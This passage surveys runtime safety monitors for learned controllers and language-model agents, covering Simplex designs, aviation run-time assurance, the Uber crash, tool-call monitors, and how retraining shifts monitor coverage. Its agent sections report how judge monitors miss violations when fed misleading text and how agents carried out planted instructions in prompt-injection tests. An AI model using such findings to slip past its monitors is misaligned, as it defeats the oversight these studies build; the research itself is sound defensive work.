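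Another experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only switch off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The monitor therefore has to predict how far the blood sugar would fall with the pump off. A deliberately undertrained controller left the recoverable region in all 1,000 test runs, but after 61 updates it no longer left the region in any run.

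These results show that retraining can make alarms rarer, but the controller was deliberately poor to begin with, so it had plenty of room to improve. The rover also faced the same obstacles in training and testing, and its monitor predicted the motion of a simulated vehicle, whereas a real vehicle's wheels might slip. After retraining, the network still needed the monitor in 8 of 1,000 runs.

### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

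For complicated machines, engineers may be unable to verify a fallback or work out its recoverable region in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, move this work to run time. Their fallback can be unverified, and can even be another neural network. Each step runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
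2. The fallback extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and ends in a condition that can safely continue forever, such as standing at the roadside.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine keeps the old plan and carries out its next command. A machine that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one, whatever the two controllers do. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the monitor never interferes under three conditions: the advanced controller's commands must always leave a safe plan available, the fallback must always find a safe plan if there is one, and the monitor must accept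 every safe plan.

In one simulation, 12 robots had to cross a circle at the same time. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots reached the other side. They stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the allowed minimum of 1.7.

A second simulation used F-16 aircraft that flew towards the centre of a circle from all sides. The fallback consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Researchers had mostly analysed it for encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet:

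| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. The monitor let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes because it overrode the advanced controller only when no safe plan began with that controller's command.

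A gust of wind would eliminate a margin of half a foot, although the 1,500 feet were already three times the distance that counts as a near collision. Each plan also covers all the aircraft together, so the guarantee fails if one of them does not follow it. Checking the plans also takes too long. The researchers' laptop simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds to check, but the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. Without faster code or several processors, a real system's checks would keep running out of time, leaving the aircraft to follow old plans.

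This architecture removes the need to trust the fallback, but engineers have to trust a much larger monitor. The stopping-distance check is one line of arithmetic, while the F-16 monitor contains a flight simulator, and an error in the simulator could make an unsafe plan look safe.

Researchers have more recently tried to let the learned component keep control for longer without making the check too slow. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that prepare an algebraic condition in advance and predict only one control period ahead. Other designs start with such a prediction and calculate further only if the predicted state is outside the recoverable region. Some combine several fallbacks. If a car can either brake or move into an empty lane, its monitor can wait to switch until only one of these manoeuvres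 would still work. All of these designs depend on how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

In aviation, this pattern is called run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM first published rules for it in 2017, under the number F3269, and still lists the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), as active. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the revision. The group includes people from the US aviation regulator, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center.

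Under F3269, engineers first define the bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and then a tighter threshold at which the monitor activates the fallback. In the stopping example, the bound is a distance of zero and the threshold is 23.25 metres. The fallback has the space between the threshold and the bounds in which to recover, and the run-time assurance has failed if the aircraft crosses the bounds. Engineers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They should also set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent chattering.

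In F3269, "coverage" means a set of operating conditions, not a share of failures. Engineers determine the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only in conditions that belong to both sets. Detecting a spin therefore adds nothing to coverage if no fallback can end the spin.

The monitor and the fallback may use only assured data, which engineers have sufficient evidence to trust. An "input manager" checks all other data before they use it. For example, it rejects a compass heading above 360 degrees and compares readings from different sensors. The learned component needs no such assurance, so developers can improve it after certification with fewer new approvals. ASTM warns them not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed component. It also noted that, when it wrote the standard,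 there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with learned components, so the practice offers a route to approval but does not guarantee it.

The standard's first example is a ground-collision avoidance system like the one on the US Air Force's F-16s, in which the unassured component is the human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16's system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

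### What a geofence monitor has to measure

Ground-collision avoidance works without learned perception because the terrain is fixed and already mapped. A geofence monitor is even simpler, needing just the coordinates of the fence and the aircraft's position and velocity, which satellite navigation and motion sensors can supply.

The limit still depends on the fallback. For example, two drones might fly straight at the fence at 20 metres per second, each with a delay of 0.3 seconds. A multirotor that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 46 metres to stop. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn away. Banked at 30 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 71 metres and needs about 77 metres including the delay. A wind of 10 metres per second towards the fence increases this to about 144 metres. The 50-metre limit of the geofence monitor described earlier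 would therefore be enough for the multirotor in still air, but not for the fixed-wing drone. Any possible error in the measured position has to be added to these distances.

Monitors can make similar checks for road vehicles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes checking whether a high-level command would still allow a car to avoid restricted regions, reach its checkpoints and stay within its remaining budget. A conventional program can calculate much of this from a map and the car's known position, but it can't use them to determine whether someone is crossing the road.

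### The Uber crash of 2018

The stopping-distance check needs to know how far away the nearest obstacle in the car's path is. The Uber test car described earlier, which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had a LiDAR unit, eight radars and 11 cameras. The NTSB reconstructed how its software interpreted their measurements of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
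| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changes in classification spanned about 4.4 seconds. After each one, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

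The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber had also designed the software to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The software therefore planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The last fallback was the human operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds while her phone streamed a television show.

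A check that ignored the classification might have prevented the crash. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 28 metres away when the pedestrian was first partly in its lane, 1.5 seconds before the impact. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. With a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. At the software's own braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 8.5 metres per second, half the actual impact speed. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a sensor would have reported her immediately and that the brakes would have reached full force by the end of the delay.

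The car had a separate emergency brake, built in by Volvo, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between the systems if both sent commands. F3269 would have required a switch that always passed on commands from exactly one system. In Volvo's simulations, its brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. But the simulations assumed ideal sensors. Volvo's system also had to recognise the pedestrian, so the simulations do not show that a monitor can work without recognition.

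Uber later changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, which allowed both systems to run together. It also stopped suppressing the brakes and began keeping an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed.

### Partial answers for road vehicles

Radar and LiDAR can measure the distance to an object without identifying it, and ordinary code can compare this with the stopping distance. It is harder to decide which objects are in the car's path. In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the centre of the lane 23.25 metres ahead lies 2.7 metres to one side of a straight line from the car. That is more than half the width of a lane, so a sensor pointed straight ahead will measure the distance to a car parked beside the road. The monitor can use the steering angle to check a curved path, but this doesn't help just before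 the bend, when the wheels are still straight.

Checking a wider area causes more false alarms. The pedestrian in Tempe was outside the Uber car's lane for about four seconds after the first detection. A monitor that also checked the neighbouring lane could have braked much earlier, but it would brake for slow traffic in that lane too. Such false alarms can cause rear-end collisions, and they can lead designers to delay or weaken braking, as Uber did. Certified control makes it easier to check the car's own lane, but it can still miss someone who has just stepped off the kerb.

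A monitor with its own sensors is less likely to miss the same object as the learned component. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to perception and has the learned and safety parts cooperate. It relies on different algorithms or types of sensor, because identical copies of a program share its design errors. But heavy snow can affect cameras and LiDAR together, and a second sensor can disturb the first, as with the conflicting radars in Tempe.

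The fallback may need perception too. A car that brakes in its lane needs to detect only what is ahead, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing is dangerous. If the fallback has to pull over instead, a person or a system must first check that the roadside is clear.

Many developers restrict where their vehicles can drive. Uber's system could be switched on only along routes that the company had already mapped, and its cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The crash happened inside the permitted area, because a geofence doesn't keep other people out. Lower speeds help more directly. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and 25 miles per hour. With the braking and delay from the earlier example, a car needs about 40 metres to stop from the old limit of 45 miles per hour, but only about 14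 metres from 25. The monitor then needs to check a much shorter stretch of road, where sensors are more reliable and fewer irrelevant objects can trigger the brake.

A dedicated track changes the task so that a monitor can check the spacing between vehicles without learned perception. Suppose driverless shuttles run on a fenced track, and each measures its position with wheel sensors and markers in the ground and reports it by radio. A conventional monitor in each shuttle can compare the gap to the shuttle ahead with the distance its own shuttle needs to stop. If the radio fails, the monitor can assume that the shuttle ahead has stopped at its last reported position, which is safe as long as no shuttle reverses. A fallen branch or a person who climbs the fence would still be a danger, so the operator would need simple obstacle sensors or frequent inspections, and evidence that such events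 are rare. The track also has to be built and maintained, and the shuttles can't travel anywhere else.

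## Checking the actions of software agents

A monitor for a software agent avoids much of the perception problem that a car's monitor faces, because the agent's actions arrive as exact data. A language-model agent acts through tools, which are programs that send an email, transfer money or run a command. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, and ordinary code then carries out the call. A conventional monitor can read "transfer 400 euros to account 17" without interpreting an image. It also doesn't have to allow for a stopping distance, as a car's monitor does, because no money moves until the code runs.

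But many rules for agents depend on what a text means, and nobody can specify that exactly either.

### Between the proposal and the action

An ordinary program has to ask the operating system, through a system call, to open a file or send data, so the operating system can check every request. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) proposes that tool calls play the same role for agents. A monitor would sort calls by whether their effects can be reversed (a draft can be deleted), compensated for (a mistaken charge can be refunded) or neither (an email can't be unsent), and would require special authorisation for irreversible ones.

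The model usually chooses its next tool call from a long conversation. In *ActGov* (2026), the monitor reduces the conversation history and the proposed call to a fixed set of records. A deterministic function returns "allow" or "deny" from those records alone, and the tool runs only if the answer is "allow". *NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. If the agent writes that a customer has passed an identity check, such a monitor looks for the result of that check. It decides in microseconds, without a language model.

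The monitor, its rules and its records must be out of the agent's reach.

Blocking a call can help agents complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short Python conditions that compare a call's arguments with the current database before the call runs. A forbidden change to a booking might leave the data in a state where the agent can no longer complete its task. If a condition blocks the change, the agent can still try something permitted.

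### Three rules for an assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user, under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed total per day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

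Simple code can decide the last two. For the revocation rule, the monitor stores a single bit, sets it when the user revokes access, and blocks every later message. This works if the user revokes access with a button, but if the user writes "I'd rather you left my contacts alone", something has to interpret the sentence first. The rule on personal data always requires interpretation. The monitor can easily look up the recipient, but no short program can decide whether a text contains personal data.

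Ray's first result assumes that the monitor can evaluate every condition without error. The monitor should be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals leads to a violation, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes an action in a sequence that obeys the rule.

A monitor can be both if and only if two conditions hold. First, every violation of the rule must become final at a definite point, after which no action can repair it. Rules of this kind are called safety properties. Second, the monitor must have enough memory to detect that point. It can then follow the sequence of actions and block any action that would complete a violation.

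Conversely, a transparent monitor cannot enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions breaks such a rule even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still have continued lawfully. The monitor has to allow each action because the sequence might still turn out to be lawful, so it allows the entire violation.

Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An unconfirmed payment never definitely breaks this rule, because the confirmation could still come later. The monitor has to allow the payment because some users will confirm it, but it cannot recover the money when others don't. A monitor that could hold each payment until the user confirmed it could enforce the rule, but Ray's monitor must decide immediately whether to allow an irreversible action. Designers can avoid the problem by requiring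 confirmation before payment, which simple code can check.

The theorem also treats a blocked action as having no effect at all. It ignores delays, and it ignores what the agent tries next.

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) consider what a monitor can control and observe. A monitor can suppress the agent's actions, but not those of the user or the outside world. It can enforce "the agent never submits an outdated form", but not "the form is never outdated", because the user may edit the form at any time.

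In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helps a woman, Oma, renew her passport. A check finds her draft complete, and the agent asks to mark it as ready, but Oma may have edited a field since the check. If nothing recorded the edit, the monitor has the same information as if she had changed nothing, so it must allow the request in both cases or block it in both. Alglave and Cousot prove that the most permissive sound monitor allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation consistent with the monitor's information. More computation can't replace the missing record, so the designers have to add a service that reports edits.

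### The daily transfer cap

Suppose the assistant may transfer at most 1,000 euros a day to any one recipient. The monitor keeps one running total for each combination of recipient and day, starting at zero:

```
before each transfer of v euros to recipient k:
    day = date from a trusted clock
    if spent[k, day] + v > 1000:
        block the transfer
    else:
        spent[k, day] = spent[k, day] + v
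        make the transfer
```

Here is what it does with five proposed transfers to the same recipient:

| Proposed transfer | Total so far that day | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 400 euros | 0 | 400 | Allow |
| Monday, 500 euros | 400 | 900 | Allow |
| Monday, 200 euros | 900 | 1,100 | Block |
| Monday, 100 euros | 900 | 1,000 | Allow |
| Tuesday, 200 euros | 0 | 200 | Allow |

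The proof is short. The monitor is sound because each total starts at zero and rises only after the monitor has checked that the new value is within the cap, so no total ever exceeds the cap. It is also transparent because it blocks only transfers that would break the rule.

The test uses the total as it would be after the payment. A monitor that compared the total with the 1,000-euro cap after each payment would correctly raise an alarm at 1,100 euros, but only once the money had gone. It would limit the excess to a single payment, but a payment can be any size. If the first transfer of the day were 50,000 euros, the total would already be 49,000 euros over the cap when the monitor raised the alarm. No fallback could recall that payment, unlike a drone, which a fallback can turn back before it reaches the fence.

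A real implementation must reject negative amounts, since they would lower the total. The test and the update must form one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two transfers of 600 euros were proposed at the same moment, the monitor could check both against a total of zero. The update must also come before the transfer, because a crash between the two could otherwise leave a payment unrecorded. With the update first, such a crash leaves the recorded total too high, and the monitor may later block a permitted payment.

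Engineers may also want to analyse a set of rules before using it, for example to find out whether each rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that this is impossible in general for rule languages with two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. Such counters can imitate any computer program, so the analysis would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The transfer cap avoids this problem because its totals only rise. Once a total has passed the cap, its exact value no longer matters, which leaves finitely many cases. Recipients also don't affect one another, so analysing one is enough. If the designers let refunds lower the totals, the monitor could still enforce the cap, but Ray's method of analysis would no longer cover it.

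The cap limits how much a mistake can cost per recipient, and a second counter could limit the day's total across all recipients. Neither checks whether the assistant should be paying at all, so a payment of 900 euros to the wrong supplier passes both tests.

### Personal data and the fallible judge

Ordinary code can find a credit card number in an email, but it cannot reliably tell that "our new colleague in Lisbon is back from rehab" reveals a person's medical history. Steinder and Franke note that no formal policy language yet gives decidable answers about natural language, and that current systems therefore rely on language models as classifiers. These classifiers are themselves learned monitors, so they need checking too, which leads to a regress.

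In Ray's model, the judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the monitor blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. For each miss rate, the information available to the judge determines a minimum false-alarm rate, and no combination of rules or models using the same information can achieve a lower one. This result assumes that the monitor's decisions don't influence what the agent proposes.

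Even a judge with a small miss rate is likely to let a violation through if a run contains enough attempts. If the judge misses each violation independently with a probability of 5 percent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempted violations gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Ray also shows how to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on the expected miss rate. Suppose engineers have 19 examples of known violations and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the next violation resembles the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all the others. The expected miss rate is then at most 5 percent. With fewer than 19 examples, the method can guarantee 5 percent only by blocking everything.

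That happened in Ray's main experiment, in which 23 language models had to distinguish 35 harmful instructions from 97 ordinary user requests. Only half of the harmful instructions were available to set the threshold, so all 23 judges blocked everything at the 5 percent target. At 10 percent, Gemma 2 9B missed about 1 percent of the harmful instructions but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary requests. The judges saw the instructions without context. On a separate set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, a model with 32 billion parameters missed about 4 percent of the harmful calls and wrongly blocked about 4 percent of the harmless ones, so the share of harmless actions blocked under a given guarantee depends heavily on the judge and the material.

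The guarantee fails if violations stop resembling the examples, and people who want to mislead the judge can make this happen. When Ray added misleading text to what the judges read, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

Ray then ran a small agent through 949 test runs in which the material it read contained hidden instructions from other people. Without a monitor, the agent carried out the planted instruction in 45 runs. With a 3-billion-parameter judge as the monitor, it did so in 4, but the judge blocked 78 percent of all calls, and the agent's success rate on its real tasks fell from 25 to 18 percent. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. Recordings of an unmonitored agent are therefore not enough to predict how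 well a monitor will work. These were small models, and stronger judges should make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to measure their error rates.

Designers can sometimes replace a question about meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data, with a stricter rule that code can check. For example, the monitor can block every email to a recipient who is not on an approved list, or hold it for a person to read. No personal data then reaches unapproved recipients by email unless a reviewer releases it, but harmless emails are also blocked or delayed.

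Another substitute is to track where data came from. *Tether* (2026), a verified rule engine for agents, has an example rule that forbids the agent from uploading a copy of a particular data file. The monitor only needs to record which copies the agent made, not interpret the file's contents. *Tether* can express this rule precisely when copying and writing are separate tools with named arguments. When the agent has only a general command line, each action is a string of text, and the rule becomes an approximation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that rules about a sequence of actions require trustworthy records of where data came from, because a harmful sequence can consist entirely of ordinary calls.

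### Enforcement in the operating system

A single command from an agent can start other programs that open files and connect to the network, but a monitor on tool calls receives only the command. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the monitor in the operating system's kernel, where it can check the actions of every program the agent starts.

They first examined what people actually ask of coding agents. Many software projects include a file of instructions for agents, and the researchers collected these files from 64 popular projects. They found 1,361 rules:

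| What a monitor needs to check the rule | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An understanding of the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The content of files | 38% | Prefer one kind of variable declaration |
| One action | 29% | Never push changes directly to the main version |
| Several actions in order, or the path of some data | 16% | Run all tests before committing |

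ActPlane covers the last two groups, 607 rules in all. The rule about tests is similar to the transfer cap but needs only one bit of state. A successful test run sets the bit, any change to the source code clears it, and the agent may commit its work only while the bit is set. For rules about data, the kernel attaches labels to files and programs. A program that reads a file of passwords takes on that file's label, and a rule can then block the program's network connections.

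Most instructions don't name the exact commands or files they concern. "Run all tests" means something different in each project, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model read each project and translate its rules into ActPlane's language. All 607 translations compiled, and each cost about 3 cents. About two thirds of the resulting clauses only send the agent a reminder, and the rest block an operation or stop the program responsible. The agent may add rules while it works, but it cannot weaken rules that were in place before it started.

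To test the system, the researchers chose 38 rules and recorded 190 pieces of simulated work, 114 with a violation and 76 without. A language model then judged whether the agent ended up obeying the rule:

| Monitor | Violations corrected, of 114 | Errors on compliant work, of 76 | Right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48% |
| Text patterns for tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45% |
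| Data tracking between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 49% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 54% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 76% |

The two versions of ActPlane detected about the same share of violations, 75 and 77 percent, but the agent's behavior afterwards differed greatly. The agent seldom found a permitted action when it received only a generic refusal, but nearly always did when it received a message such as "run the tests first".

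The kernel applies its rules deterministically, but a language model wrote those rules, and most of the mistakes came from flaws in them. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, while overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 errors on compliant work. After the model revised its rules once using the missed cases, detection rose to 95 percent. That figure is inflated because the researchers tested the revised rules on the same cases that had prompted the revision.

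Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to elicit unsafe actions from an agent, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those (74 percent), but also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it. In the other 28, the harm was in the content of a message or file, or in a change inside a separate service that the kernel monitor did not observe. Better instrumentation could catch the changes inside services, but detecting harmful messages and files would require evaluating what they mean.

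The monitoring itself adds little running time. Replaying an agent's work took 1.9 percent longer with 32 rules loaded. Building the Linux kernel, a much more demanding job, took up to 8.4 percent longer with 100 rules.

### Can a language model tell which rules are checkable?

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asks whether a language model can decide which rules to check with code and which to send to a judge model. A single rule often contains conditions of both kinds. For example, a firm may have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Sending the day count to the judge model wastes a model call, but using code to check materiality is worse, because the code might approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict and nobody would notice.

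Rhodes had four models label 832 conditions as checkable or not. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases and poorly on conditions from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act. No model was consistently the most cautious. GPT-4o called only 1 percent of the conditions that require judgement in regulations checkable, but 71 percent of those in the rules of a working credit agent. The agent's rules mention fields such as "customer consent logged", which makes them look mechanical. All four models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates may no longer hold. A newer reasoning model did even worse on the agent's rules, but it was small.

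Keeping only the conditions that all four models called checkable worked well for regulations, where 97 percent of the conditions kept were actually checkable. It worked less well for the credit agent's rules, because the models made the same mistakes as one another. There, 83 percent of the conditions kept were checkable, compared with 67 percent of all the conditions in that set.

Rhodes next tried to replace the models' judgments with a test. A language model wrote a check for each condition, and the filter admitted the condition only if the check agreed on every test case with a second language model that served as the reference judge. The filter admitted 43 of 173 conditions from the AI Act, and 34 of those 43 (79 percent) were truly checkable.

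Most of this apparent success came from conditions on which the judge always gave the same verdict. A check that always returns that verdict agrees perfectly without testing anything. The filter admitted 16 such conditions, and all were checkable. Of the 27 admitted conditions whose verdict varied, 18 were checkable, or 67 percent. Choosing at random among the conditions with varying verdicts would have given 62 percent, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. A check that agrees with the judge also reproduces the judge's errors. The true labels for the AI Act also came from a language model, which makes all these percentages less certain.

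A later version of the filter uses three requirements instead of a judge. The check must read only fields the agent cannot write, changing a field must be able to change the verdict, and rewording the record must not change the verdict. The filter rejects a check that reads "customer consent logged" if the agent fills in that field itself. Of the credit agent's 73 conditions, it admitted 20, of which 17 were checkable, while agreement among the four models admitted 41, of which 34 were checkable. Its precision was about the same, but it moved half as many conditions to code. A model still extracts the facts that the check uses, and a "fact" such as "the agent gave no advice on restructuring" can itself be a judgement.

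A person can sort a short list like the assistant's three rules once, before the agent starts work. Rhodes is concerned with firms that must follow thousands of rules written by others, which nobody has sorted in advance. These firms can send every unsorted condition to a judge or a person by default. This costs more, but they can see the expense of unnecessary judgements, whereas nothing would alert them to a violation that faulty code had approved.

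## How retraining the component changes what the monitor catches

Developers often retrain a learned component after it has gone into service but leave its monitor unchanged. Retraining changes which failures the component produces, and the monitor's coverage depends on those failures, so coverage measured before retraining may no longer be accurate.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, use the example of a program that calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2. A simple monitor raises an alarm if the result is above 1, which no sine can be. Suppose a bug doubles every result. If all inputs are equally likely, the monitor catches about 74 percent of the wrong results, and this share is its coverage. If a programmer replaces this bug with one that halves every result, the coverage falls to zero because no result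 is above 1. Popov and Strigini conclude that defining a monitor's coverage requires assuming a particular component or a range of possible ones.

For a given pair, the accident rate is, as before, the component's own crash rate × (1 − coverage). Both factors can change when developers retrain the component. In an example with invented numbers, an emergency brake prevents 95 percent of rear-end crashes and 10 percent of sideways crashes. The table compares an old driving network with two possible results of retraining it:

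| Per million kilometres | Old driver | Retrained, no new failures | Retrained, some new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes without the brake | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Sideways crashes without the brake | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Coverage | 78% | 38% | 31% |
| Crashes with the brake | 22 | 18.5 | 27.5 |

In the middle column, coverage falls by half although the car is safer, because retraining mostly removed crashes that the brake would have prevented anyway. In the last column, the driver alone crashes 60 percent less often than before, but the car with the brake crashes 25 percent more often.

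Popov and Strigini name only one kind of improvement that is certain to help: the new version gets some cases right that the old one got wrong, and makes no mistakes where the old one was correct. The sine example shows that the remaining wrong results must also not change into ones that the monitor misses.

Engineers can also misjudge a monitor's overall coverage by weighting each driving condition by the time spent in it. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of failures on motorways and 40 percent in towns, and the car spends 90 percent of its time on motorways. The average weighted by time is almost 90 percent. But if 80 percent of the driver's failures happen in towns, the monitor catches only 51 percent of them. Each condition should be weighted by its share of the driver's failures, and those shares change with every retraining.

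### One driver at five stages of training

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated car to test whether retraining the driver changes the monitor's coverage, and found no earlier study of this effect. If coverage stayed constant, developers could measure it once and then measure only the driver's own crash rate after each retraining. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory.

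The driver was a single neural network that turned sensor data into driving commands. It learned by trial and error, and the researchers saved a copy at five stages of its training. The monitor had no learned parts and used a LiDAR sensor that the driver did not use. It compared two successive scans to track objects and estimate their speed relative to the car, and it braked if the car came too close to an object to stop in time.

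The researchers chose 150 starting points in a simulated town, each with a route through 15 other places. They combined these with four traffic levels and four random seeds to make 2,400 scenarios for each stage. The default traffic level was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

In each scenario, the car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same commands with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard. Two seconds is enough warning for a car at the top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, because it covers 28 metres in that time and needs about 20 metres to stop with the braking and delay from the stopping-distance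 example.

In default traffic, the results were as follows:

| Stage | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

From stage 2 to stage 5, the crash rate of the driver alone fell by 42 percent. The monitor's coverage also fell, and the car with the monitor crashed slightly more often. This increase was larger in heavier traffic. With twice as many vehicles, the driver alone crashed 26 percent less often at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the car with the monitor crashed 18 percent more often. With twice as many pedestrians, or twice as many of both, the car with the monitor crashed about 14 percent more often.

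If the developers had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174, so their estimate would have been 39 percent too low.

Terrosi and colleagues argue that the driver learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to prevent a crash, and that the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor. This explanation is plausible, but the published rates do not show which kinds of crash remained. At stage 5, the monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes at every traffic level.

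### How far the result goes

Even at stage 5, the driver crashed about once every 3.5 kilometres in default traffic, so it was far from a commercial product. Terrosi and colleagues used one simulator, one monitor and one course of training, and they present their numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

The figures also have no margins of error. Each trip ends at the first crash, so each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes. The fall from 76 to 57 percent is far too large to be chance. The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. By a rough calculation, two equally safe cars would show a difference of 18 percent or more about one time in ten. For the four traffic levels together, the probability of such a result is nearer one in 40. The car with the monitor also did best at stage 2, and from stage 4 to stage 5 it became safer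 at every traffic level.

By design, this monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, whereas a real one can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. In the heavier traffic, the monitor raised a false alert in up to 1 percent of simulation time steps. At ten steps a second, that is up to one false alert every ten seconds on average, although they probably come in clusters. A car that braked for all of them would drive very differently from the one in the study.

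Preliminary results in an earlier presentation, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2021), showed a smaller fall in coverage. Coverage was 82 percent at stage 2 and 74 percent at stage 5, almost the same as at stage 1. The size of the fall therefore seems to depend a good deal on the details of the experiment.

### Evidence from other systems

Nobody seems to have repeated the driving experiment, but researchers have tested the same monitor on components of different quality. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions with known solutions. In mathematics, one judge rejected 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. Nearly all the judges showed the same tendency. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy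 for a judge to notice, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

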